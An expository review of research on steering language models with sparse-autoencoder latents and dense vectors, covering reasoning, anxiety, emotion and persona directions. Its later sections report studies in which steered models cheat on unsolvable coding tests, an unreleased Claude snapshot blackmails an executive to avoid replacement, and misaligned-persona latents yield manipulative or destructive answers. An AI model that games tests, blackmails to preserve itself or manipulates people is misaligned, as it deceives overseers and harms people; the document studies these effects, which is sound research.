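Fang and colleagues then used the latents to correct wrong solutions. They added "wait" to the end of each solution so that the model would continue, and steered the continuation. A small network, the router, chose one of 15 latents (three per strategy) for each case. It had learned from thousands of other problems which latents tend to lead to a correct answer in which situations. The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions that ended up correct.

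| Method | Llama: MATH-500 | Llama: AIME 2025 | Llama: GPQA | Qwen: MATH-500 | Qwen: AIME 2025 | Qwen: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reflect and retry | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Adding "wait" only | 21 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| "Wait" and a dense vector | 22 | 2 | 9 | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| "Wait" and an SAE latent | 33 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 14 | 12 |

The 7% absolute accuracy improvement reported in the abstract is the average gap between the last row and the "wait" row, and it reflects the combined effect of the latents and the router. The margin over dense vectors is 5 points. The Llama model's gain on MATH-500 is the clearest, and several of the others are within the margin of error.

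"Accuracy" here means the share of wrong answers that the method fixed, so the effect on the overall score is smaller. On MATH-500, the Llama model was wrong on 495 of 4,000 attempts, so fixing 33% of those errors instead of 21% adds about 1.5 points to the overall score.

In real use, nobody would know which answers were wrong, so the steering would also apply to the 3,505 correct ones. If it made 5% of those wrong, the gain of about 163 corrected answers would disappear. Harmful overthinking at that rate would not be surprising, given what Caldarella and colleagues found, but the steering team didn't measure it.

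In a smaller experiment, the team subtracted the Llama model's verification latent throughout its reasoning on AIME 2024. Verification became about 30% less frequent, the reasoning became 14% shorter, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. That drop is one problem out of 30, too small a difference to show whether the removed checks were useful or overthinking.

### A latent for surprise

If doubt and re-checking help, it may be because they make the model argue with itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models work by simulating a conversation between several points of view. They compared R1 with DeepSeek V3, which shares its base model, on 8,262 problems. At equal trace length, R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective.

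Kim and colleagues then steered a single latent in the same distilled Llama model that Galichin and colleagues used, but at layer 15. Latent 30939 is associated with expressions of surprise in conversation. They report that turning it up improved reasoning accuracy, partly by making the model verify and backtrack more. They compared it with random latents, some conversational and some not, a control that Galichin's study lacks.

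Turning up the latent also activated a wider range of latents with labels about personality and expertise. The team interprets this as more voices joining the discussion, but that reading depends on the labels being right. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written something like "Oh!" will tend to give a reason for the surprise, and in the middle of a calculation a likely reason is a mistake. The latent could then improve accuracy by prompting a search for errors, without simulating a discussion between different voices.

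In training experiments that don't depend on labels, the team rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format, and the models still began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models first trained on conversation-style reasoning improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training.

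## Llama 3.3 and Qwen3: one latent at the first token that starts step-by-step reasoning

Galichin and colleagues and Fang and colleagues each steered a model that reasons at length on almost any problem. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions*, which He and colleagues published in January 2026 under a different title, tests whether steering can start reasoning in six models told to answer immediately. The researchers steered one or a few latents only while the model chose its first token. On school math, the models wrote out steps and got many more problems right.

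### Finding the latent

People usually get a model to reason by asking it to, with a phrase such as "let's think step by step", which is called chain-of-thought prompting. He et al. wrote two prompts for each model. The direct prompt ended with "Give me the answer directly without explanations." The step-by-step prompt asked the model to break the problem into logical steps, listed three stages to follow, and specified the wording of the final sentence.

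He and colleagues ran both prompts on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset that O'Brien's team also used, and looked for latents that were more active under the step-by-step prompt. Then they steered with these candidates one at a time to see which ones made the model reason. The steering test matters because the prompts also differ in length and format, which could explain a difference in activity. They scored the final results on GSM8K's separate test problems.

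Steering increases the latent's activation only at the first generated token. The unmodified model then continues from its own text. The steered latent was 13709 at layer 50 in Llama 3.3 70B and 8629 at layer 19 in Llama 3.1 8B. Both come from SAEs that Goodfire has published.

A single latent was enough only for the two Llama models. He and colleagues steered five latents at once in each of the two Qwen3 models and ten in each of the two Gemma 3 models. They trained the Qwen SAEs themselves. They report that the SAE for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model has 26,624 latents, but one of the five steered latents is number 66,391, so there is a mistake somewhere in the description.

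### Results on math, logic and science

Llama 3.3 70B solved 46.7% of the GSM8K problems under the direct prompt. With latent 13709 turned up at the first token, it solved 88.8%, compared with 96.1% under the step-by-step prompt. The steered answers averaged 53 tokens and the step-by-step ones 268.

For three smaller models, He and colleagues also tried a dense steering vector. In the second test in the table, the model must work out the order of three objects from a few clues. This task comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

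| Model | Latents pushed | GSM8K (%): direct | GSM8K: dense vector | GSM8K: latents | Logic (%): direct | Logic: dense vector | Logic: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 50.8 | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

Users can turn off Qwen3's reasoning with a switch in the prompt. He and colleagues added this switch to Qwen's direct prompt, along with an instruction to write a single sentence and no intermediate steps. The steered model still reasoned through the problem, and its answers grew from 32 tokens to 141. He and colleagues conclude that the intervention acts on the model's internal computation and not just on how it complies with the prompt.

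Steering improved scores little on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and some scores fell. The step-by-step prompt doesn't reliably help there either, so this fits the idea that the latents start reasoning and do nothing else. On some questions that mainly need recall, the steered model generated text saying that step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary, and answered directly.

### Does steering do more than change the first word?

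The direct prompt kept answers very short, at an average of 17 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, and many must have been just a number. A model that has to give the number immediately can't write out intermediate steps, which is a severe handicap in multi-step arithmetic. The low direct scores are therefore mostly due to this handicap, and steering may do no more than remove it.

A case study in He and colleagues' own paper points this way. On one GSM8K problem, the most likely first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16" and "12". Turning up latent 8629 made "Let" the most likely first token. An answer that opens with "Let" will probably continue as an explanation, whatever happens inside the model afterwards. Xie compared the fading effect of steering on Gemma to adding a guiding word to the prompt, and the comparison seems to apply here too.

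Earlier work shows how much can depend on the first token. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) tried several of the model's most likely first tokens, instead of only the top one, and let the model continue from each. It didn't change the prompt or the model's activations. Some continuations reasoned step by step, though the prompt didn't ask for it, and in those cases the model was more confident in its final answer.

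When He and colleagues steered latent 8629 even one token later, most of the gain disappeared. Steering later still left accuracy close to the unsteered level, and by then the model had often started to write the answer. When they steered the top ten latents together, the effect faded more gradually with delay and the model wrote longer text.

An easy control that would settle much of this is to start the model's answer with "Let", without steering any latents, and measure how many problems it solves. If it solves about 73%, the latent is a way of choosing the first word. He and colleagues don't report this control. The opposite test would be to steer the latent but let the model output only the final number, so that any gain could not come from written steps.

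The result is still informative, because steering with one direction, the same for every problem, can override an instruction to skip the working. But the accuracy figures fit both the claim that steering switches on a reasoning mechanism and the weaker claim that it gets the model to write out steps again.

The saving in tokens has a similar problem, because the steered model's 53 tokens may reflect the difference between the two prompts more than the latent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's step-by-step prompt required three stages and a set closing sentence, which lengthen any answer, while the steered model was still prompted to be brief. A fair comparison would use a prompt that asks for brief reasoning.

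### A different direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, also intervene only once, at the last token of a direct prompt, and get larger gains without an SAE. They let the model reason through a question and saved its activity at every token. Then they reran the question with the direct prompt, replaced the activity at the last prompt token with one of the saved vectors, and checked whether the model now answered correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 17% of the saved vectors led to the right answer.

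For each question, they averaged the vectors that worked (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻) and combined them into a direction:

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated its activation vector at the last prompt token to point along d, keeping the vector's length the same. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached by reasoning normally, and it used 19 tokens per question instead of 197. In one arithmetic problem, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after long reasoning. With the rotation, it wrote four short lines and reached the correct answer, 48.

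The 85% score is unattainable in practice because sorting the vectors requires knowing the right answer. When a question has a few fixed options, sorting vectors by whether they lead to the correct option is nearly the same as sorting them by which option they favor, so d may encode the answer itself. Rotating toward c⁻ instead gave 9%, far below the direct prompt, which is consistent with this.

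When they averaged the question-specific directions over all the questions in a task and used the resulting vector for every question, accuracy stayed at 46% and the answers averaged eight tokens. The latent from He et al. is also one vector for all questions, but it does raise the GSM8K score, probably because it changes how the answer opens, which is common to all math problems. The extra accuracy of the question-specific directions must come from information about the particular question.

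### What the controls exclude

As a control, He and colleagues replaced latent 8629 with randomly chosen active latents from the same layer, ten times. Accuracy on GSM8K averaged 26.1%, close to the unsteered model's 24.5%, and the answers averaged 29 tokens. So steering just any latent doesn't make Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning.

They also tested whether the latent just tracks the vocabulary of step-by-step answers. Using a prompt they call pseudo-CoT, they told the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", do no calculations, and then give the answer. Latent 8629 was even less active under this prompt than under the direct one. Prompts containing "Think carefully" or "Explain how you get the answer" activated it, in some cases more than the step-by-step prompt did.

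This rules out a detector for those three words or for any long, orderly answer. But a latent that marks the start of an explanation of a solution would give the same pattern, because the pseudo-CoT prompt asks for a restatement and no explanation. The test also measures only when the latent is active, which is a poor guide to the effect of steering with it, as the coffee and Morocco latents in Llama showed.

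A bigger difficulty comes from the appendix, which reports how active latent 8629 normally is. He and colleagues recorded its highest activation over the first 20 tokens of each answer to 200 GSM8K problems. The average was 0.10 under the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 under the direct prompt. They describe the link between prompt and latent as strong, but the correlation is 0.14, so the prompt accounts for about 2% of the variation in activation. The standard deviation under the step-by-step prompt was 0.41. Activations can't be negative, so a spread that large around an average of 0.10 suggests that the latent was inactive in most answers and active in a few.

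If so, Llama 3.1 8B usually reasons step by step without much help from this latent. He et al. conclude that chain-of-thought prompting works by activating specific latents, and that steering can activate them instead. Their data support the second claim better than the first. They steered with a strength of 15, which would be about 150 times the latent's average peak if the two numbers are in the same units. Steering that strong could start the reasoning in a different way than the prompt does. The latent might still matter at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, which this measurement may not have covered.

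The choice of latents also depends on the data. He and colleagues repeated the search on GPQA and the logic task and compared the top 25 candidates from each. They measured overlap as the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents across both lists.

| Pair of datasets | Overlap | Latents in common, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and the logic task | 0.09 | 4 |
| GSM8K and GPQA | 0.11 | 5 |
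| GPQA and the logic task | 0.28 | 11 |

The latents found in the GPQA search improved performance on GSM8K and the logic task, but not on GPQA. This is decent evidence that several different latents can start step-by-step answers, not just one.

### Latents against dense vectors

In He and colleagues' results table, the latents beat the dense vector on every model and both tests. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' results but not with AxBench's. On Llama 3.1 8B, the margin is only about five points on each test. The dense vector had no effect on Qwen3 and very little on Gemma.

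The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations at the last prompt token under step-by-step and direct versions of GSM8K problems. It therefore captures how the model reads the two prompts, including their different closing words, which may affect the comparison. The best strength was 10 for all three models, which suggests that only a few values were tried. The latents had also already passed a steering test, and on Qwen and Gemma a group of five or ten latents was compared with a single vector.

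A dense vector can do better. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the model's activity over all tokens instead of using only the last one, and drew on about 300 questions from three benchmarks. They added the vector either once, while the model processed the prompt, or weakly at every token. With the single injection, Llama 3 8B scored 79.15% on GSM8K, against 73.9% with a step-by-step prompt. Its average over four benchmarks was 71.5% with steering and 69.8% with the prompt. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the gap was about one point.

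We can't tell from those numbers whether the dense vector caused the good reasoning, because the results include no unsteered model. Instruction-tuned models often write out their working without being asked. In Zhang and Viteri's example, the unsteered Mistral model already worked through a problem about basketball teams in numbered steps, but it got the wrong total because it counted only one of each school's two teams. Steering usefully corrected this mistake, but it didn't start the step-by-step reasoning.

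Li (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reports that steering with either SAE latents or directions computed directly from the model's activations improved reasoning, which would make the SAE optional. Wang, Ma and Xu, in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, argue that adding a fixed vector is too rigid and unconstrained a way to bring out reasoning in base models.

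### Suppressing 25 latents

He and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving Qwen3-4B the step-by-step prompt and subtracting the contributions of its top 25 reasoning latents at every token of the prompt and answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the answers stayed long. They read this as evidence that the latents contribute to correct reasoning and that length alone isn't enough.

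| Qwen3-4B | Direct prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | With 25 latents suppressed (%) | Tokens, before and after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.5 | 61.1 | 12.1 | 421 / 479 |
| Logic task | 83.2 | 98.8 | 62.8 | 458 / 401 |
| GPQA | – | 18.8 | 21.7 | 510 / 476 |

The suppression experiment acts on 25 latents throughout the text, whereas the steering experiment acts on five at one token. A latent that only starts the reasoning would be needed only at the start, so suppressing latents throughout the text can't show that they matter for starting the reasoning. He and colleagues also tuned the size of the subtraction separately for each dataset.

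With the latent suppressed, the model scored 22 points lower on GSM8K and 20 points lower on the logic task than it did when answering directly. If suppression had only switched off the reasoning, accuracy should have dropped to about the direct-answer level. The larger drop looks more like damage to the model, like the damage the philosophy latent did to Phi-3 Mini. A control with random latents could detect such damage. McKenzie and colleagues ran one on Llama, but He and colleagues don't report one.

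Unfinished answers could explain part of the fall in accuracy. On GPQA, the step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens, which looks like a limit of 512, and the 18.8% score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Answers cut off before the model stated its choice would explain both numbers. The 61.1% on GSM8K also looks low, since the older Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90% with step-by-step reasoning in Mehrafarin and Konstas's runs. Suppression made the GSM8K answers longer, so more of them may have been cut off. The same limit would make steering look better by lowering the step-by-step score that Qwen's 60.0% seems to match.

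### Starting to reason and reasoning well

He and colleagues also tested their method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which Galichin and colleagues found the doubt latents. With a direct prompt, the model solved 36.8% of GSM8K problems, using 66 tokens on average. It solved 74.8% with steering, using 651 tokens, and 77.4% with the step-by-step prompt, using 694. On the logic task, steering raised accuracy from 41.6% to 96.4%.

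What a model writes after steering therefore depends on what it learned to write in training. The distilled model again wrote a trace of nearly its usual length, whereas Llama 3.3 70B, which has had no reasoning training, wrote only a few lines of working. The distilled model and Qwen3, which was also trained to reason, already reasoned by default, and steering overrode an instruction not to.

Galichin and colleagues turned up a latent for doubt during a long trace, in a model that would have reasoned anyway, whereas steering at the first token starts the step-by-step reasoning. When He and colleagues steered models that were already following a step-by-step prompt, the scores barely improved. Latent 8629 was also no more active in correct step-by-step answers than in wrong ones (a correlation of −0.02), so its activity doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is going well.

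## Anxious reasoning: what has been shown and what has only been reported

One claim about SAE steering is that turning up a single latent can put a reasoning model into an anxious mode, in which it frets over a problem instead of solving it. This seems plausible given the cases so far, in which one latent made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as a bridge and another made Llama 3.3 70B work through problems it had been told to answer at once. The claim could be true, but nobody seems to have published a first-hand account that names the model and the latent, gives the steering strength and includes the transcripts.

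### Where the idea may have come from

The closest published observation concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model lists SAE latents among the tools used to investigate its behavior. According to Claudius Papirus's video about the card, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, Anthropic observed "answer thrashing", in which the model works out one answer but is driven to write another. During these episodes, latents for panic, frustration and anxiety were active.

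This second-hand account describes latents that became active by themselves. It doesn't mention anyone turning them up, so we can't tell from it whether they affected the reasoning. They may simply fire on any text in which somebody keeps getting a problem wrong.

A better starting point for a steering experiment is latent 149 at layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues steered. Neuronpedia labels it "expressions of fear or anxiety about various situations or topics", but the page gives no steering result. GPT-4o mini wrote the label based on passages from SlimPajama, a large collection of general text, so the label is weak evidence of what the latent does in the model's own reasoning.

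People may also have described doubt as anxiety. Galichin's uncertainty latent 61104 would be easy to describe that way, although turning it up made the reasoning shorter.

### What "anxious" can mean

A model can write about anxiety without sounding anxious. Latent 8702 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a likely example. Neuronpedia lists "anxiety", "anxious", "disorder", "sickness" and "distress" among the words its direction promotes most. If steering with it works as that list suggests, the model should produce something like an article on anxiety disorders, which could be calm. But steering may not work that way, because the latent is very early in the model, and Arad and colleagues found that early latents in Gemma rarely steer toward the words they promote.

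A model's prose can also sound anxious while its subject stays the same. For example, the model might apologize, write in capitals and say that it can't cope while solving an arithmetic puzzle. A human reader or another model can rate how anxious the prose sounds, but this rating measures only style.

Finally, a model's decisions can change. It might abandon a solvable problem, cheat on a test or treat a harmless scene as dangerous. This meaning matters most in practice, and testing for it requires scoring what the model does.

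*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studies a change of this kind in a model that reads images as well as text. It reports that steering toward fear shifts the model's decision criterion for hazards, or roughly how much evidence it needs before it reports one. The researchers first checked their intervention on a task with four emotional classes. Scaling selected neurons toward zero reduced the share of fear examples the model recognized by 12.9 points and changed the average for the other three classes by only half a point. Steering gave usable results only in a narrow range of strengths. Of the three emotions they tried, one had usable strengths in both directions, at −0.5 and +0.5, and another had none.

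### What a documented case would contain

A documented case would first have to name the exact SAE, because a latent's number identifies it only within that SAE. Retraining the SAE may not produce the same latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random starting values, and only 4.8% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Those SAEs were trained on the output of the layer's neurons, so the figure may differ for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Publishing the steering vector would let other people repeat the experiment without the SAE.

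The researcher would also have to report the steering method, the tokens steered, the length of the added vector, and the results at several strengths. Those results would show whether the anxious behavior appears only at strengths just below those at which the text becomes incoherent.

Measuring how often the model becomes anxious would take enough problems. Suppose the unsteered model gives up on 20% of problems and the steered model on 30%. With 50 problems in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

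√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. It would take about 150 problems per condition for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

The usual controls, random directions and unrelated latents, matter more here than in most steering experiments because a damaged model can look worried, as in the suppression experiment by Cheng and colleagues. A latent for anger or sadness would be another useful control. If steering it produced the same fretting, the effect would be at most general agitation.

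The test isn't difficult to run on latent 149, since Kim and colleagues have already steered a latent for surprise at the same layer of the same model and compared it with random latents.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is the strongest evidence that an emotion-like direction can change a reasoning model's decisions. It uses dense vectors, not SAE latents, so it doesn't show that any single latent could do the same.

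Anthropic's researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity and extracted a vector for each emotion. On a large set of other documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

They also tested whether the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In each prompt, a user says they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice, and only the dose varies. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model answers, and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

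The steering test most relevant here used coding tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then used a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, which passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

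Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat more often on a set of such tasks, and steering toward "calm" made it cheat less. The increase is better evidence than the decrease, because steering could also reduce cheating by damaging the model's ability to find the shortcut. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating.

The style of the reasoning didn't reliably reveal the change. With "calm" turned down, the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebrated when the tests passed. With "desperate" turned up, cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical. Someone reading transcripts for an anxious mode would have missed those cases, and could also wrongly take a trace full of "wait" as evidence that the model's decisions had changed.

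The team ran a second steering test on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model, playing an email assistant at a fictional company, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, this snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" raised that rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

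Turning down "nervous", the vector closest to anxiety, increased blackmail, and Anthropic suggests that this removed the model's hesitation. Turning "anger" up moderately also increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The effect depends on which emotion is steered and how strongly, so the label "anxious" alone isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

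Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. When the model writes a story, they track the character's emotion and may return to the assistant's afterwards. This is some evidence against a "mode" in the sense of a lasting mood. If a researcher steers at every token, any lasting effect could come from the steering itself.

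### Distress in Gemma 3 27B

Some models sound distressed without any steering. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high. Gemma 3 27B reached that level in over 70% of eight-turn conversations, and its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. The rate was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's highest-scoring responses broke down into capital letters, crying emojis and phrases such as "I give up. Seriously."

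The difference seems to come from the later stages of training. The researchers gave models the same opening of an answer to continue. Models trained only to predict text behaved similarly across three families. Instruction tuning then made Gemma's continuations more frustrated, and made those of Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, less so. When the opening was neutral, 6% of the tuned Gemma's continuations scored high for frustration, compared with 2% for the untuned Gemma and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo.

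Telling Gemma to stay calm helped only partly, so the researchers collected calm answers it had written under such prompts. They paired 280 of these with frustrated answers to the same questions and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the calm ones. This training didn't reduce scores on math, reasoning or emotion benchmarks.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked instead for the neurons responsible. They reused the setup on four impossible puzzles, with 20 conversations per puzzle. After two rejections, 62.5% of the final answers scored 5 or more, compared with 10% of the first answers. To build a dense vector at layer 30, they averaged the model's activity at the end of the 82 high-scoring answers and subtracted the same average for the 80 first answers.

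Besides distress, the vector probably represents the fact that a user has just said the model is wrong, because first answers come before any rejection and most high-scoring answers come after one.

They added the vector while the model processed a short question, and traced which neurons in layers 30 to 45 it acted on directly. They found about 100 candidates at each of four positions in the text. Claude Haiku then read the passages that activate each neuron and the words it promotes, and kept 41 neurons that seemed related to distress. One promotes "guilt" and "mistake", and several promote "sorry" or "apologize".

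To test these neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski multiplied each one's output to the residual stream by −4, so that it pushed in the opposite direction, four times as hard. The table lists this intervention with the other two. The tests differed, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Intervention on Gemma 3 27B | Average score, before / after | Answers or conversations scoring 5 or more (%), before / after |
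|---|---|---|
| Reassuring prompts | 4.3 / 2 | – / 10.5 |
| DPO on 280 pairs | – | 35 / 0.3 |
| 41 neurons reversed | 5.1 / 3.9 | 66 / 31 |

MMLU and TruthfulQA scores were unchanged to three decimal places. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so even one more or one fewer correct answer would have changed its score at that precision. The neurons probably have little influence on how the model answers exam questions, which supports the researchers' view that the edit is specific to distress.

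It's less clear what the edit changed. Several of the neurons produce apologies, which the scoring scale counts, so part of the drop could come from the model apologizing less. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and don't report a control with 41 other neurons. They also didn't test whether the edited model was less likely to give up on a puzzle it could solve.

Still, Gemma is a good model for this kind of test because it produces distressed text that could be removed. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers steered models along a direction that produced expressions of distress, then removed that direction from the weights. They caution that finding no change may not tell us much, because their models show no distress on neutral prompts even before the removal.

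These are neurons, not SAE latents, but the distinction may matter less than it seems. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main finding is that about 55% of the active transcoder latents in the later half of Gemma 3 27B closely match a single neuron. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they predict a layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't check whether any of the 41 distress neurons closely matches a transcoder latent.

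### Steering latents for neuroticism

In an informal experiment posted to a forum, an independent researcher fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to adopt a personality given by numbers in its instructions, such as 0.90 for neuroticism, the trait that covers anxiety and worry. Some SAE latents had correlations of around 0.9 with the neuroticism number, but steering with them hardly changed the model's behavior.

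The researcher then built a dense vector from anxious and calm prompts, and a separate judge found that this did make the model's answers more neurotic. When the researcher broke the vector down into SAE latents, almost none of the largest components were latents that tracked the number. Steering with the top 8 components raised judged neuroticism by 0.88 per unit of strength, the top 32 by 2.08 and the top 128 by 1.09.

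A combination of latents can make a model sound more neurotic, but the experiment doesn't show that one latent can. The uneven effect of adding more latents also suggests the measurements are noisy. The conclusion about the number-tracking latents is weak too, because in 90 answers the neuroticism number in the prompt had no correlation with the neuroticism of the text (−0.015). The fine-tuned model was evidently ignoring the number, so there was little reason to expect latents that only track it to control behavior. The judge scored the personality expressed in the text, not decisions.

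A second forum post, *sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in gemma 3 1b*, reports steering along directions for pleasantness and intensity of emotion. It checked the steering by measuring whether the model's internal vectors became more similar to the added direction. Adding a direction to a vector moves it that way, so the check shows that the code worked, but not whether steering affected the model's text or decisions.

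### Persona latents

The best-documented case of one latent changing a model's whole manner involves misalignment rather than anxiety. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers then traced this effect in GPT-4o to a few "misaligned persona" latents, for traits such as toxicity and sarcasm.

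Arditi, in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), partly repeated this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Arditi trained an SAE with about 131,000 latents on each model, then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice and measured how this changed their average activity just before they began to answer. The candidates were the 200 latents whose directions were closest to that change, though they were not very close. The best of the ten latents chosen from layer 11 of Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.134 with the change, so its direction accounts for less than 2% of the change's squared length.

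Arditi tested the candidates by steering with each one at several strengths on 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and measuring the probability of the bad option. This tests decisions, though very simple ones.

The longer answers show a change of character. One Llama latent fires on prompts that ask a model to play an evil persona without safeguards. Turning it up made the model wish for mass destruction and choose dictators as dinner party guests. Turning up a latent for psychological manipulation made it describe how it would control its subjects if it ruled the world, and turning up a latent for nonsense made it give surreal advice on how to make money. In these examples the model still answered the question, whereas the Golden Gate latent had mostly changed the topic.

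The post prints one or two answers per latent, so it doesn't show how reliably the character appears. Removing latents gives better evidence. Arditi set ten latents to zero in each misaligned model and collected 512 answers to open questions. The share of misaligned answers fell significantly, though not to zero, and the text stayed coherent. Because the experiment removed all ten latents together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The activity of the same latents also rose by a surprising amount in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, so their activity alone isn't a reliable sign of bad behavior.

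OpenAI tested single latents more systematically in a later post. The researchers turned each latent down in a misaligned model and up in a separate model with no misaligned behavior, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Researchers could test an anxiety latent the same way, by turning it up in a calm model and down in one that already sounds distressed, such as Gemma 3 27B.

One of the ten Qwen latents, whose label is about hopelessness, despair and giving up, comes closer to the anxious-mode claim. Arditi lists it among the latents related to misalignment but shows no steered answers for it, and Qwen2.5 7B isn't a reasoning model.

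### Behavior and feeling

These experiments establish that directions linked to emotion or character can change both how a model writes and what it chooses to do, but not that the model feels anything. They compare the model's output with and without steering, and that output would be the same whether or not any experience accompanied it. Anthropic states this limit for its own results, and uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behavior modeled on human emotions and driven by the model's internal representations of them.

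Claudius Papirus reports that Opus 4.6, interviewed before its release, described answer thrashing as perhaps the most plausible candidate for something like negative experience in a system like itself. This description doesn't settle whether the model has such experience, because a model that has learned from human writing could produce it either way.

The uncertainty makes it harder to decide what to do about distressed output. Soligo and colleagues argue that reducing it could become a moral duty if it reflects genuine internal states. Their DPO training also reduced the signs of negative emotion in Gemma's internal activity, but they warn that in more capable models, removing the expression without the cause might not be enough. Anthropic worries that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to hide its internal state. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a similar concern about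 their own method, an edit to a few dozen neurons, which if used carelessly could remove one of the more readable signs that a model is in a difficult internal state.

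## Gemma 3: do "reasoning latents" track reasoning or words?

A model can write "wait" and "let me check" without checking anything, so a latent that fires on careful-sounding text may respond only to the wording. This is a serious problem for research on reasoning models, most of which finds latents by comparing their activity on reasoning text with their activity elsewhere. ReasonScore, which Galichin and colleagues used, even starts from a list of ten words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues tested latents found by such comparisons in six models, mainly Google's Gemma 3, and concluded that none of them tracked reasoning. The study came out in January 2026 and later appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

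Ma and colleagues count a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it is clearly more active on text that contains reasoning, does not fire on non-reasoning text that uses the same phrases, and keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning. They call this definition intentionally strict.

### Choosing the candidates

The team compared ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, with two sets of reasoning traces. One set covers 1,000 hard math problems, with traces written by Gemini and DeepSeek R1. The other covers general questions. They cut each text to 64 tokens, recorded every latent's highest activation in it, and computed Cohen's d:

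d = (average on traces − average on ordinary text) / s

Here s is the standard deviation within the two groups. If a latent peaks at 5 on traces and 3 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then d is 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. The team kept the 100 latents with the highest d in each setting. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across settings, so they do separate the two kinds of text.

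But the texts differ in much more than reasoning. Models wrote the traces, often in a formulaic style full of "I need to", whereas people wrote most of the ordinary text. Across the six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, the top 100 latents for the math traces and the top 100 for the general traces shared only 11 to 32 latents. Such a small overlap would be expected if many of the latents track the style of a particular dataset.

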